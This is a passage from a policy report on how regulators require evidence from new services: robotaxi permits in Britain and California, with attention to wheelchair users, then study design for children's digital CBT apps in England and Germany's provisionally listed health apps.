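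Respondents to the consultation had asked for much more. Of the 169 respondents, 125 answered the question about accessibility reports. Besides the ramp success rates that one council proposed, they wanted data on waiting times, passengers' ages, the number and share of trips that disabled people made, and how many of those trips used a ramp or lift. Some wanted yearly targets and live public dashboards. One local authority wanted each report to name the disability groups the company had consulted and show how their advice had changed the vehicles and booking tools. Even a technology developer that wanted limits on reporting said reports on a service could properly cover subjects including accessibility, reliability and passenger experience.

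The department made none of these compulsory. It used the responses to prepare guidance and set up an Accessibility Advisory Panel, which has no statutory powers, to advise on accessibility and further guidance. The panel may also consider what companies should report. It could recommend a good list of figures, but companies would have to report them only if DVSA wrote that requirement into their permits.

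The guidance in *Self-driving vehicle pilot scheme* asks companies for more information than their public reports are likely to contain, but most of it is for the regulator's use. Applicants must submit an accessibility plan. They should also record and investigate every problem that a disabled person raises about booking, contacting the company, emergencies, getting in and out of the vehicle, or travelling with an assistance dog. Companies must tell DVSA about trips they failed to begin or complete, though the guidance doesn't ask them to report disabled passengers' trips separately. The department "may wish to collect" information on how the services support accessible travel, but companies aren't yet required to provide it.

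The guidance also describes an agreement under which the department could share a company's non-personal data with researchers and, where this is in the public interest, with the public. By signing it, a company could give the consent that section 88 requires. A company that breaks the agreement risks losing its vehicle special order, a separate exemption that its driverless cars need to use the roads legally. This gives the department a way to enforce data-sharing before the fines take effect, though the penalty may be too severe to use for minor breaches, such as a missing spreadsheet.

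### The first months

No company is known to have published a report under section 87(4), because the first paid service didn't use the new permit. In August 2026, TfL gave private hire licences to cars that use self-driving software from Wayve, a British company, for supervised trips booked through Uber (Ingham, 2026, *TfL licenses robotaxis for supervised Uber trips in London*). The service began carrying paying passengers on 3 September. Popa explained that this licence requires a licensed driver to sit in the driver's seat, be ready to intervene and remain legally responsible throughout the journey, even while the software is driving. The reporting duty applies only to permits under Part 5, so Uber and Wayve don't have to publish anything under it.

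They were not necessarily avoiding the reports. A driverless service must also pass a safety assessment, show that it is secure against cyberattack and obtain local consent, and an annual report on accessibility is a small burden by comparison. They may also have had no real choice. The Act allows permits for trials, and the government's consultation response sets vetting rules for drivers on board permitted services. But DVSA's *Apply for an Automated Passenger Service (APS) Permit* invites applications only from companies that plan to carry passengers without a safety driver.

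It is unclear whether any company has received a permit since. DVSA's application page listed none on 24 November 2026, but a page for applicants might not list permits anyway. When the London Assembly Transport Committee published *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) in October, no fully driverless passenger service had started anywhere in Europe.

The committee, which examines London's transport policy, found that the vehicles on trial in the city were not wheelchair accessible. Companies proposed to run them without a driver who could help older or disabled people board safely. If DVSA received an application for such vehicles, section 87(3) would oblige it to consider how little anyone would learn from the service about carrying wheelchair users. DVSA could still grant the permit, perhaps because people would learn something about carrying blind passengers.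 The company's report could then describe its steps for wheelchair users, such as referring them to another taxi firm, even if its cars had carried none of them.

TfL has more power over this than section 87(3) provides, because DVSA can't grant a permit for London without TfL's consent. TfL could refuse consent, in writing and within six weeks, unless the company provided accessible vehicles or agreed to publish figures on disabled passengers. The London Assembly Transport Committee urged TfL to require clear plans for accessibility and data-sharing in its guidance on consent. But TfL had given no date for that guidance, and if an application arrives before TfL is ready to answer, it will be treated as having consented unless it replies within the six weeks.

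### When a company can use another licence

An evidence condition attached to one kind of licence covers only the companies that use that licence. The London service shows how easily a new product can reach the public by another route, even when nobody is trying to avoid the condition. Lawmakers could instead attach the duty to the activity, for example by requiring reports from anyone who carries paying passengers in a car that drives itself for most of the journey, whatever licence they hold. California's permits come closer to this, because they cover self-driving services with a driver on board as well as those without.

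A duty of this kind must define carefully which cars it covers. Including every car with automatic braking would require thousands of ordinary taxi drivers to report on technology that makes little difference to their passengers. But if the duty covered only cars that never need human help, companies could avoid it by keeping someone nominally in charge. A test based on how much of the journey the software drives would be harder to evade, though the regulator would need data from the car to apply it.

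Records from the period with a driver on board would also provide a baseline. The same cars serve the same streets, with someone present to fold a wheelchair or guide a blind passenger to the door. If the company later removes the driver, a change in failed trips or waiting times among disabled passengers would help to show how much the driver had contributed. This comparison is possible only if the company collects the figures while the driver is still on board.

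Britain could recover some of this without new legislation. DVSA could ask an applicant for records from any service it has already run with a driver, and treat missing records as relevant under section 87(3). TfL could ask for the same records before giving its consent. If companies knew this in advance, they would have a reason to start keeping them while they still operate under a private hire licence.

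The gap may be temporary for robotaxis, because a company that wants to stop paying drivers will eventually need the permit and will then have to report. If companies in another industry could sell exactly the product they want without a permit that requires evidence, they would have no commercial reason to apply for one.

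## Choosing what must be reported and published, as California did for robotaxis

British regulators can decide permit by permit which figures a company must report. In California, the CPUC listed the required figures in its 2020 decision, so every company that charges for driverless rides must report the same ones. The decision also set four goals: to protect passenger safety; to spread the benefits of the technology to all Californians, including disabled people; to improve transport for everyone, particularly disadvantaged and low-income communities; and to reduce greenhouse gases and air pollution, particularly in disadvantaged communities. California identifies disadvantaged communities by census tract, which usually has 2,500 to 8,000 residents.

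The CPUC set no target for any of these goals. It decided to collect data first and discuss targets at later workshops, so until then progress could be judged only from the data.

### The figures and the questions they fit

Under the 2020 decision, a company running paid driverless services submits a record of every trip, monthly totals, quarterly counts of complaints and incidents, and written answers to nine questions.

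| What the company reports | Question it helps to answer | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Time, date and census tract of each request, whether the company fulfilled it and, if not, why | Do requests from poorer neighbourhoods fail more often? | Whether the passenger was poor |
| Time of each pick-up, and whether the passenger asked for a wheelchair-accessible vehicle | Do wheelchair users wait longer than other passengers? | How long people waited before giving up |
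| Monthly totals of wheelchair-accessible rides requested, fulfilled, and unfulfilled because no vehicle was available | What share of these requests succeed? | How many people never asked |
| Number of wheelchair-accessible vehicles in service at the end of the period | Could the company serve wheelchair users at all? | Whether the vehicles were in service the rest of the time |
| Complaints and incidents by category, and any payments to the people involved | Which problems are becoming more common? | Until 2025, when and where most of them happened |
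| Miles driven with and without passengers, and type of fuel | How much do the cars add to traffic and pollution? | How people would otherwise have travelled |
| Written answers about accessibility and work with advocates | What has the company done for blind passengers? | Whether it helped |

The share of wheelchair requests that a company fulfils is easy to compute, but readers also need to see the number of requests, because the share can rise while the company provides fewer accessible rides. Suppose passengers request 1,000 accessible rides in a month. The company fulfils 600, or 60 per cent, and has no accessible vehicle available for 250. Staff would have to check the trip records to find out what happened to the other 150. If many wheelchair users then give up on the service and requests fall to 500, of which the company fulfils 400, the share rises to 80 per cent even though the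 company is providing a third fewer accessible rides.

The counts leave out blind and deaf passengers. Earlier rules for pilot services required companies to report the number of "accessible rides" but didn't define the term. Waymo proposed counting any ride that used a feature developed for disabled passengers. This would have included blind people, but it would also have let a company with no wheelchair-accessible vehicles report thousands of accessible rides. The CPUC chose to count only wheelchair-accessible rides, while stressing that accessibility means more than that. Separate counts for each group would be better, but companies would need to know which passengers belong to each group. The California Council of the Blind worried that the data would reveal who was disabled, and the CPUC does not require companies to ask passengers about their disabilities.

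The trip records show whether a passenger paid, but not how much. The Greenlining Institute had argued that a service is accessible only if people on low incomes can afford it. A company could offer rides in every poor neighbourhood at prices that few residents can pay, and nobody could tell from its trip records.

### San Francisco's objection

The CPUC published a draft of the 2020 decision before voting on it. The San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency and San Francisco County Transportation Authority objected in *Opening Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2020) that the goals "serve only as statements of principle". The agencies had earlier proposed that companies make some progress towards the goals before getting a permit. They now accepted that targets could wait, but argued that the proposed data could not show progress.

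The draft required data on completed trips but not on failed requests, and the San Francisco agencies said this would leave the data incomplete. It also did not require data on whether each passenger had asked for an accessible vehicle. The agencies wanted every applicant to submit a plan for serving disabled people, which the public could criticise beforehand and compare with later reports. They thought monitoring a company's progress would be impractical without such a plan.

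The CPUC rejected the plans because, in such a new industry, they might be speculative. It let companies outline their intentions in the quarterly reports instead. But it added failed requests and requests for accessible vehicles to the trip records. In the discussion, the CPUC says it is too early to collect response times for wheelchair users, but the order at the end requires, for each trip, the time of the request, the time of the pick-up and whether the passenger asked for an accessible vehicle. Anyone with the full records can therefore work out how much longer wheelchair users wait.

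San Francisco's objection is still partly valid. The CPUC can use these records to see whether the gap in waiting times is growing or shrinking, but it has no target to judge the gap against.

### From quarterly totals to single incidents

A quarterly total of complaints does not show what needs fixing. Suppose wheelchair users make 12 complaints in three months. If ten concern the same hospital entrance, the company may only need to move the pick-up point. If the complaints come from all over the city, the vehicles or the booking app are more likely to be at fault.

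This is why the CPUC replaced the totals with individual records in November 2024. Staff could already ask for details of an incident, but the CPUC considered one-off requests less efficient and less open to the public. It also thought that patterns in complaints and traffic citations might reveal a problem before someone was seriously hurt.

The complaint counts still need a denominator. For complaints from wheelchair users, the number of accessible rides they requested would be better than the fleet's mileage, because most of those miles may not involve wheelchair users.

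The San Francisco County Transportation Authority wanted companies to link each citation to a trip. The CPUC declined for the time being to require links between incidents and trips. Staff may be able to match many of them anyway, since both sets of records include the vehicle's identification number and the time. They can't match a passenger's complaint that no vehicle came.

The 2024 decision also added stoppages to the required reports, after robotaxis had blocked traffic, obstructed light rail and impeded emergency crews. CPUC staff first proposed requiring a report whenever a car put itself into a safe state after a fault. Companies wanted to report only cars that someone had to retrieve, while San Francisco thought every call for remote help could be informative. The CPUC decided to count cars that have stopped, can't continue without outside help and remain in place for a set time.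 Companies must describe each stoppage of two minutes or more. For those of 30 seconds or more, they provide monthly fleet-wide figures, including the average and median time to resolve them. These can differ greatly. If nine stoppages last one minute and a tenth lasts 51, the average is six minutes and the median is one.

Companies must state whether the car blocked a crosswalk or a kerb ramp, which a wheelchair user may need to cross the road. They must also state whether anyone was on board, whether the ride reached its destination and, if staff had to attend, when they arrived. They don't have to state whether the passenger could get out without help, so a ten-minute wait looks the same in the data whether the passenger could have walked away or was strapped into a wheelchair.

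Waymo suggested limiting the reports to stoppages with a passenger on board. The CPUC refused, because an empty car might have been on its way to someone who was then left stranded. Waymo and an industry association also warned that data on routine driving could mislead the public. The CPUC called this concern premature, since staff could decide how to present the data once they had it.

### Burden and small services

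CPUC staff had wanted some of the data every month. Cruise, then a rival robotaxi company, said it would have to hire people and divert others from improving the service. The companies also doubted that the CPUC had enough staff to analyse monthly data. The CPUC kept quarterly reports, but staff can ask for information sooner if they need it. Waymo and Zoox, another robotaxi company, asked for at least 180 days to prepare for the new requirements. The CPUC gave them less than two months but simplified the rules for stoppages in the first quarter.

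To avoid duplication, the CPUC agreed to accept copies of the crash reports that companies already send to the federal road safety regulator. This makes the state's evidence depend on a rule that the federal government can change. San Francisco pointed out that the federal order behind the reports was due to expire in May 2026, so the CPUC authorised its staff to continue or modify the requirement if that happened. A permit that relies on another regulator's reports needs a similar fallback.

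The sharpest disagreement about the burden of reporting concerned pilot services, which carry passengers for free. Companies running these services had reported only basic totals. San Francisco and a taxi workers' group wanted them to report in full, because the results could inform decisions about later paid services. The companies replied that full reporting would be hardest on firms that were not yet earning money. The CPUC answered that the risks to passengers and the public don't depend on whether anyone pays a fare, and that the basic totals had given its staff too little information to evaluate the pilots.

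The CPUC requires a pilot service to report in full for any quarter in which it provides more than 300 trips, or about 100 a month. It had first proposed a threshold of 300 miles, which a single car could cover in a few days. Two of the four active pilot companies exceeded 300 trips between March and May 2024. A company that provides no service in a quarter now only has to sign a statement, instead of submitting reports full of zeros as it previously did.

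A threshold based on trips is simple, and it spares small companies work that would produce little useful evidence. But it ignores who the passengers are. A pilot that takes 90 frail patients to hospital each month would stay below it, while one that drives 110 students home each month would have to report in full. The smaller service would still report its wheelchair-accessible rides, but not its complaints or individual incidents. For services aimed at vulnerable users, a regulator could set a lower threshold for incidents and keep the higher one for detailed mileage and charging data.

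### What companies can withhold

On paper, California's rules strongly favour publication. Under the 2020 decision, a company that wants to keep part of a report secret must identify the exact fields and the legal basis for withholding them. If it argues that secrecy serves the public interest, it cannot rely on its own economic interest alone. If it argues that publication would put it at an unfair disadvantage, it must name the competitors and explain the harm. The CPUC also refused an industry request to presume the data confidential.

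In practice, companies have withheld data for long periods without proving their case. On 22 April 2024, the CPUC's website listed eight quarters of reports from paid services, all with redactions. It described the claims behind all these redactions as still under review, although the oldest report had been due almost 22 months earlier. In November 2024 the CPUC again postponed a ruling, because companies had not yet had a chance to make claims about the new types of data.

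The burden of proof does little good if the data stay hidden until the regulator rules. One remedy would be a deadline after which the CPUC publishes any field it has not ruled on. Britain has a similar rule, under which a licensing authority that does not reply within six weeks counts as having consented. Personal information would need an exception, because nobody can undo its release.

Companies have claimed confidentiality for some of the detailed information on trips, incidents, complaints and vehicle charging that they report for their paid services. They must mark each hidden entry as redacted and leave the column in place, so readers can see what is missing. As of November 2024, no company had claimed confidentiality for a pilot report, so anyone could read the basic totals from free services in full.

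In 2020, several local and regional agencies asked for the power to demand data directly from companies. The CPUC refused to give cities more control, arguing that local rules could be inconsistent with one another. A city that wants to know whether wheelchair users wait longer in its poorer districts may therefore have to use the redacted reports, as an outside researcher would.

Before the 2024 decision, San Francisco proposed deciding in advance which data fields would be public. Cruise and Zoox thought the existing rules were sufficient, and the CPUC kept them. San Francisco's proposal particularly suits figures about vulnerable users. Trip counts for each census tract could help a competitor find customers, but it is hard to see how a competitor would benefit from learning that a company had failed to fulfil 40 per cent of its wheelchair requests. A permit could make such summary figures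 public from the start and limit disputes over secrecy to the detailed records.

The CPUC's proposed decision of September 2026 applies this approach to a different kind of information. It would extend the publication of operating areas to driverless pilots and to paid services with a driver on board. Tesla objected that such information contains trade secrets. In response, the proposal would make public a map, the cities and counties, hours, types of road, weather conditions and speeds, but keep the technical details behind them private. A disability organisation could use the map to check whether a clinic lies outside the service area. Trip records might not show this if nobody can request a ride there.

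The commissioners could vote on the proposal from 8 October 2026, and it has no legal effect unless they adopt it. Adopting it would not change the quarterly reports. Los Angeles's transport department, unions and taxi workers had asked for separate data on airport trips, but companies replied that their existing reports covered these trips, and the proposal does not require separate data.

Publication also helps only if the figures are right. Waymo has had to correct several of its reports, according to the CPUC. Some left out trips by guests of its employees, and another counted too many collisions and citations. The overcount of collisions made Waymo look worse, so not all the errors were in its favour. Errors like these are why a regulator should keep both the original and corrected reports and publish a note of what changed, as the CPUC did.

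### How much the figures affect permission to expand

In January 2026 Waymo asked to carry passengers in more of California and to use a new vehicle, the Ojai. CPUC staff approved the request on 14 August. According to the *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026), they could consider only whether Waymo's updated passenger safety plan met the requirements of the 2020 decision. The plan has to explain how the company protects its passengers, including disabled ones, but it does not have to show how many wheelchair users get a ride, so a company could leave most requests from wheelchair users unmet and still have an adequate plan.

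CPUC staff received 29 responses in favour, three of them from organisations concerned with blindness. These are a good sign that the service is useful to blind people, but they contain little about wheelchair users. San Diego's public transport operator protested that stalled cars could disrupt its buses, trolleys and paratransit, which serves people whose disabilities prevent them from using ordinary services. It cited a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025. Staff ruled the protest out of scope because the DMV is responsible for road safety and broader policy belongs in the CPUC's formal rule-making.

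Staff did ask Waymo for more information about how it prevents children from riding alone. Waymo described its age requirement for opening an account, how it detects minors inside the car and how it enforces its terms of service. Such a description would be more useful with a count of the minors detected, although a low count could mean either that few children ride alone or that the company fails to detect them.

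The quarterly figures can still influence the rules for the whole industry. In 2020 the CPUC planned a later proceeding to review the data and revise its regulations, and it has since opened one. In 2024 it concluded that trip data would let it evaluate disabled people's access to the services. Waymo insisted on a chance to present its own evidence before the CPUC made any finding, and the CPUC agreed. That is fair to the company, but it means somebody has to start an investigation before poor figures can lead to a finding.

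With a modest change, the CPUC could connect the figures to decisions about individual companies. It could require any company applying to expand to submit the previous year's results for wheelchair users, with an explanation if they had worsened. Staff could check that the company had supplied these without settling a question of policy.

San Francisco has wider doubts about setting goals without targets, but these have not stopped the permit either. The CPUC reports that its August 2023 decision authorising Waymo's service has withstood legal challenge.

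### Access for All and the price of missing evidence

California uses a fee to encourage better wheelchair service from ride-hailing firms such as Uber, whose drivers use their own cars. Under the TNC Access for All Act, these firms pay ten cents per completed trip into a fund for accessible transport. The CPUC's *Decision Closing Proceeding* (2026) says firms can qualify for an offset or an exemption if they meet standards for response times and completed trips. A firm that completes five million trips in a county owes $500,000 unless it qualifies for relief, which requires figures on how well it serves wheelchair users.

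This arrangement reverses the usual incentive to delay, because a ride-hailing firm keeps paying the full fee until it has the right figures. The firm also has a reason to make its figures look good, so the regulator must be able to check them.

Robotaxi companies fall outside the scheme because the CPUC regulates them as charter carriers. In 2020 Cruise cited the law behind the scheme as a model for encouraging accessible robotaxis without mandates. The San Francisco agencies thought the law was a poor fit because it was designed for companies whose drivers own the cars. They also said ride-hailing companies, which had built their services without wheelchair users in mind, were still struggling to make meaningful progress two years after the law passed. A robotaxi company chooses its own vehicles, so a permit can require it to provide accessible ones from the start.

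The legislature extended the scheme to 2032, and the CPUC then closed its proceeding on it in January 2026. A fee of this kind could still supplement a robotaxi permit. A company might decide that paying ten cents a trip was cheaper than running accessible vehicles, but the money could then pay someone else to carry the passengers the company didn't serve.

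## Designing a study that can answer the question

California's trip records can show how long wheelchair users wait, but not whether robotaxis have made them better off. Finding that out takes a study, and before it begins, the regulator and the permit holder have to decide what to measure, what to compare it with, how many people to include, how long to follow them and how to analyse the results.

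Digital therapy for children is a useful example because a public body has written these choices down. In February 2023 England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the National Health Service (NHS) on treatments, recommended four digital products for use by people aged 5 to 18 with mild to moderate anxiety or low mood while the developers gathered more evidence. The products provide cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which teaches people to test anxious thoughts and gradually face what frightens them. NICE published its *Evidence generation plan for guided self-help digital cognitive behavioural therapy* (2023) that September.

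### The outcome

An app can easily record how often a child opens it, so usage is the outcome developers will most readily offer. But usage is a surrogate endpoint, and it can mislead in either direction. A child may stop using a therapy app because it doesn't help or, as NICE pointed out, because they already feel better. If a company reports only usage, its figures can rise for years without anyone learning whether the users are well.

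NICE considered it essential to study how the products compare with routine care in their effect on symptoms and impairment. It wanted developers to use established questionnaires, such as the Revised Children's Anxiety and Depression Scale, and thought trained practitioners would administer them better than an app. It gave lower priority to usage, reasons for stopping and quality of life. It also asked for counts of suicide and self-harm, which would not show up in an average symptom score.

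Who answers the questions also matters. In OSI, one of the four products, parents learn online how to help an anxious child and have short weekly calls with a therapist. *Digitally augmented, parent-led CBT versus treatment as usual for child anxiety problems* (Creswell, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) tested OSI with children aged 5 to 12. The main outcome was how much parents thought anxiety interfered with their child's life. A parent who has spent weeks delivering a therapy may want to believe it worked. The researchers also asked the children, whose answers led to the same conclusion, so wishful reporting by parents is unlikely to explain the result.

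### The comparator

Lumi Nova, another of the four products, is a mobile game that treats anxiety in children aged 7 to 12. Gee, Teague and colleagues (2024), in *Outcomes of Providing Children Aged 7-12 Years With Access to Evidence-Based Anxiety*, analysed 18 months of its routine data. Among 224 children with scores from at least two dates, 39 per cent had made reliable progress towards goals they had set themselves and 14 per cent had moved further from their goals. The study had no control group, so it cannot show whether the game caused the progress or harmed the children who did worse. Families tend to seek help when a child is at their worst, so many of these children might have improved anyway, and some were perhaps having other treatment.

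Four designs can supply the missing comparison, with different weaknesses.

| Design | Where the comparison comes from | Best use | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised trial | Chance decides who gets the product | Isolating the product's effect | If the comparison group gets the product elsewhere, benefits and harms both look smaller |
| Staggered rollout | Areas get the product in random order, and analysts compare them with areas still waiting | Services that cover a whole area | If the company picks the order, it can start where conditions are easiest |
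| Matched comparison | Analysts pair users with similar non-users | Products that people already use widely | Users may differ from non-users in ways that nobody recorded |
| Registry | Another source has to supply it, because a registry follows only users | Rare or late harms | Nobody may know how many of the events would have happened anyway |

Creswell and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 444 families in 34 child mental health services. They decided beforehand that OSI would count as no worse than usual care if it fell short by less than 0.33 standard deviations, a measure of how widely children's scores vary. After 26 weeks the difference was 0.01, and its 95 per cent confidence interval extended only to 0.17. Among the usual-care families whose clinicians supplied details, 85 per cent received CBT, which made usual care a much more demanding comparator than a waiting list.

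Individual passengers are hard to randomise when a taxi service covers a whole district, so a staggered rollout suits robotaxis better. Suppose a service opens in 12 districts, three each quarter, in an order drawn by lot. In the second quarter, the regulator can compare disabled residents' failed journeys in the six districts that have the service with those in the six still waiting. Both groups are measured over the same months, so a snowy winter affects both. Once the last three districts open in the fourth quarter, no district is left without it for comparison, so this design is poor at detecting slow effects. A regulator that caps the early release anyway, as Guerreiro and colleagues recommended, could make the comparison for little more than the cost of drawing lots and collecting the data.

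For the children's therapies, NICE recommended a matched comparison. Before introducing the product, each service would record children who would have qualified for it, and afterwards children who used it. Analysts would use characteristics such as other illnesses and family circumstances to estimate each child's probability of being in the treated group, called a propensity score. Comparing children with similar scores removes the differences that the service has recorded, but not unrecorded ones such as how motivated the parents are. NICE also warned that the time of year could distort the comparison. If the earlier children arrived during exams and the later ones in the summer holidays, a product with no effect would appear to work.

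*Exploring Evidence Gaps in National Institute for Health and Care Excellence* (Njoroge, Unwin and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 14 NICE plans for filling gaps in evidence, covering 57 products. The essential gaps mostly concerned effectiveness compared with standard care. The plans commonly proposed prospective studies in everyday use or parallel cohorts, which follow users and non-users over the same period. These studies are cheaper than trials and don't withhold the product from anyone. But the publicly funded OSI trial shows that ordinary NHS services can carry out a randomised trial of a digital therapy for children. When a trial is feasible, a regulator should accept a weaker study only for a good reason.

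### How many people

Suppose a product harms a fraction p of its users. The chance that none of n users is harmed is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance is 0.05 when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. So if a study of n users finds no harm, the 95 per cent upper limit on the rate of harm is about 3/n. To rule out a rate above 1 in 10,000, a study needs about 30,000 users and must find no harm among them.

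In the OSI trial, nobody reported a serious adverse event. That is reassuring, but only about 220 children were in the OSI group, so the approximate upper 95 per cent confidence limit on the rate of such events is 1.4 per cent (3/220). The trial also excluded children with suicidal intent, so it provides even less reassurance about them.

If vulnerable people make up 5 per cent of users, a random sample must contain 600,000 people to include 30,000 vulnerable ones. Suppose it costs £20 to follow one person and 50p to ask a screening question. Following the whole sample would cost £12 million. Screening everyone for £300,000 and then following only the 30,000 vulnerable users for £600,000 would cost £900,000, and would lose little information about the vulnerable group. Recruiting through clinics, schools or charities could reduce the screening cost, although people in touch with a clinic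 may be more ill, or better supported, than other vulnerable users.

Deliberately sampling vulnerable people doesn't reduce the number of them that the study needs. If a product has only 10,000 vulnerable users, a study that follows all of them and finds no events can rule out only rates above about 3 in 10,000.

Many harms also occur without the product, so the study has to compare a group that has the product with one that doesn't. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level, each group needs about 16p(1 − p)/d² people, where p is the average of the two groups' rates of harm and d is the difference between them. For a rise from 1 per cent to 1.5 per cent, p is 0.0125 and d is 0.005, so each group needs 16 × 0.0125 × 0.9875/0.005², or about 7,900 people. If vulnerable users are 5 per cent of a random sample, each group needs about 158,000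 people to include 7,900 of them.

Detecting smaller differences requires many more participants. A rise from 1 per cent to 1.25 per cent takes about 28,500 people in each group to detect, and a doubling from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000 takes about 240,000. Few companies will run a trial of that size. For harms this rare, a registry linked to health records is usually more realistic, provided that someone can estimate the rate among similar people who don't use the product.

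A trial that is too small tends to find "no significant difference", which readers easily mistake for "no difference". *Estimating the Economic Value of Supported Online Parent-Led Cognitive Behavioral Therapy* (Yu, Reardon and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of a version of OSI for children aged 4 to 7 at risk of anxiety disorders. The trial randomly assigned 95 schools and included 865 children, or about 430 in each group. By the formula, detecting a fall in anxiety disorders from 10 per cent to 5 per cent requires 444 children in each group, and detecting a fall from 10 to 7 per cent requires nearly 1,400. After a year, anxiety disorders were uncommon in both groups and the difference was not significant, which leaves open whether OSI prevents some of them. In a safety study, a company could present the same kind of result as proof that its product is harmless.

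Assigning whole schools or districts increases the required sample size again, because people in the same place resemble one another. With nine children per school and a correlation of 0.05 between schoolmates, the sample must be 1 + 8 × 0.05 = 1.4 times as large, which raises it from 7,900 to about 11,000.

### How long, and what to do when the product changes

The length of the study should depend on how soon harm could appear. NICE wanted developers to measure symptoms at the start, after three months and ideally after six. It allowed three years in total, including setup and analysis. Six months is long enough to see whether anxiety returns soon after treatment, but too short to see effects on exam results or on illness in adulthood.

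Preparation can take up much of the permit period. NHS England suggested it might need up to two years to modify the national mental health dataset, so NICE thought the change was unlikely to come in time. A regulator that wants to use linked health records should arrange access before the permit begins.

Longer studies also have more loss to follow-up, which is the share of enrolled people whose later outcomes nobody records. In the Lumi Nova data from Gee and colleagues, 1,029 families were invited and 644 activated the game, but only 224 children had repeated scores for their goals. Of those 224, 32 (14 per cent) had reliably got worse. Among all 644, the rate could be anywhere from 5 per cent, if none of the other 420 children got worse, to 70 per cent, if all of them did. Neither extreme is plausible, but the true rate could be well above or below 14 per cent. Enrolling more families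 would not solve this, because the missing ones may differ from those who stay.

A long study of software also has to account for the changes developers make while it runs. In *Beyond P-Values*, Chakraborty (2026) argued that conventional trials assume a fixed treatment and stable conditions, and that neither assumption is safe for medical AI that keeps learning. In a simulated year of use, a model's ability to rank patients by risk remained steady, but from the fourth month its predicted probabilities drifted away from actual outcomes. A test at launch would have missed this drift. The simulation is only an illustration and included no real patients, but it shows why a single passed test is valid only for a limited time.

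A permit could forbid changes during the study, but that would stop the company from fixing faults. Another option is to study each version separately. If a trial with 7,900 people in each group is spread evenly over four versions, each version has 1,975 per group. The smallest rise the trial could detect for each version would then be from 1 per cent to about 2.1 per cent, instead of to 1.5 per cent with the full sample. The regulator could also define the product as the app in whatever form the company maintains it, and require both groups to be studied at the same time throughout. This keeps the full sample, but averaging the results across all four versions could hide harm caused by one of them.

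The last approach seems best for most software if the company also keeps a dated log of versions and releases large updates to a random subset of its users first. It can then compare users of the old and new versions during the same weeks. NICE requires developers to report any significant change that affects the study, but leaves them to judge what is significant. A permit could instead list the changes that count as significant, such as a new underlying model or a new age group.

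Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, proposed continuous checks with known error rates. The company that makes the software would state in advance how large a fall in performance it will tolerate, then test whether the fall since launch exceeds that limit. If it does, the company would look for the patients whom the errors affect most. They cited a review that found only 9 per cent of AI health tools registered with the FDA had any plan for surveillance after launch. Their method needs correct answers to check the software against, and these may arrive late or never. Their proposal covers only software that makes predictions and excludes language models.

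### Fixing the analysis in advance

A company with enough data can nearly always find a favourable result somewhere. If a product has no effect and analysts test 20 independent outcomes at the 5 per cent level, the chance of at least one false finding is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 per cent. Testing a single outcome at ten evenly spaced points, and stopping at the first significant result, also raises the chance of a false finding, from 5 per cent to about 19 per cent. A study plan should therefore name the main outcome, the subgroups, the dates of any early analyses and the result that would count as failure.

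The school trial of OSI found no significant difference in its main clinical outcome, whether a child had an anxiety disorder after a year. All the secondary clinical outcomes, including anxiety symptoms, favoured OSI, as did the main economic outcome. Only a decision made in the study plan about which outcome matters most can settle a dispute between a developer and a sceptic over whether such results count as a success.

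Yu and colleagues wrote their economic plan before the analysis. They measured benefit in quality-adjusted life years, which combine length of life with health. Two accepted methods convert the questionnaire on children's health into this measure, one based on British adults' preferences and one on Australian adolescents'. The gain was 0.021 years by the first and 0.043 by the second. Without a plan, the researchers could have published only the larger figure, but they had committed to reporting both. While their paper was under review, NICE raised the amount it considers reasonable to pay for a year of healthy life. The researchers sensibly kept the old threshold for the main analysis and added the new one as a check.

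### Germany's provisional health apps

Since 2020, doctors in Germany have been able to prescribe health apps from an official directory, and statutory health insurers pay for them. The Federal Institute for Drugs and Medical Devices (BfArM) decides which apps to list. An app in a lower risk class can be listed provisionally before its maker has proved any benefit. The maker then has 12 months, or 24 at most, to demonstrate a medical benefit or an improvement in care that matters to patients. Makers of apps in the higher class IIb must have proof before listing.

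By the end of 2025 BfArM had listed 74 apps, according to GKV-Spitzenverband (2026), the insurers' national association. Only 14 had proof of benefit when they joined, and the other 60 were listed provisionally. Of those 60, 34 had become permanent, 16 had left the directory and 10 were still provisional. About one in five of the 34 were listed for a narrower use than the maker had wanted.

Of the 50 provisional apps that had received a decision, 16 (about a third) lost their place, so the regulator does enforce the condition. They lost it because their makers hadn't shown a benefit, which doesn't establish that the apps were useless or harmful. BVMed, a trade association of medical device makers, called the insurers' conclusions one-sided and wanted more discussion of whether BfArM's requirements were too high or unclear.

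The deadlines have been less firm. sinCephalea, an app to prevent migraine, was listed in October 2022. BfArM removed it after 24 months for lack of proof, but a court ordered its return while the maker sued. It finally left the list in January 2026, and by then the maker was insolvent. When an app fails, insurers can reclaim only the payments made after the first year. They may lose more than €10 million they paid this maker.

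The successful apps have a better type of evidence than NICE usually requests. The *DiGA-Report 2025* (2026), from the app makers' association Spitzenverband Digitale Gesundheitsversorgung, says that the makers of all permanently listed apps submitted randomised trials. This is a considerable achievement for small software companies working to a deadline, but it doesn't show that the trials were good. A randomised trial can still lose half its patients or compare an app only with a waiting list.

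A trial before permanent listing also can't show how an app performs years later. Germany's Digital Act of 2024 therefore introduced a duty to measure outcomes in use, according to *Ausgestaltung der DiGA-Verordnung* (2026), an entry in the German lobbying register by the diagnostics industry association VDGH. Under a draft regulation from 2025, makers would regularly send BfArM data on how long and how often patients use each app, how satisfied they are and how they rate their health. BfArM would publish the results in the directory, and the first data would be due in April 2027.

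Both the insurers and the makers' associations oppose this duty as bureaucracy from which nobody will learn anything. They have an interest in saying so, since they also dislike the related requirement to tie prices to success, but their objection has some basis because the planned data resemble a registry without a comparison group. The data could show that patients abandon an app within a week, or that their health ratings drop after an update, but not whether patients are better off than they would have been without the app. Adding results by age, disability and pregnancy would make the data more useful, particularly because the 2024 Act opened the scheme to apps for pregnancy and maternity.

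### Early recommendations in England

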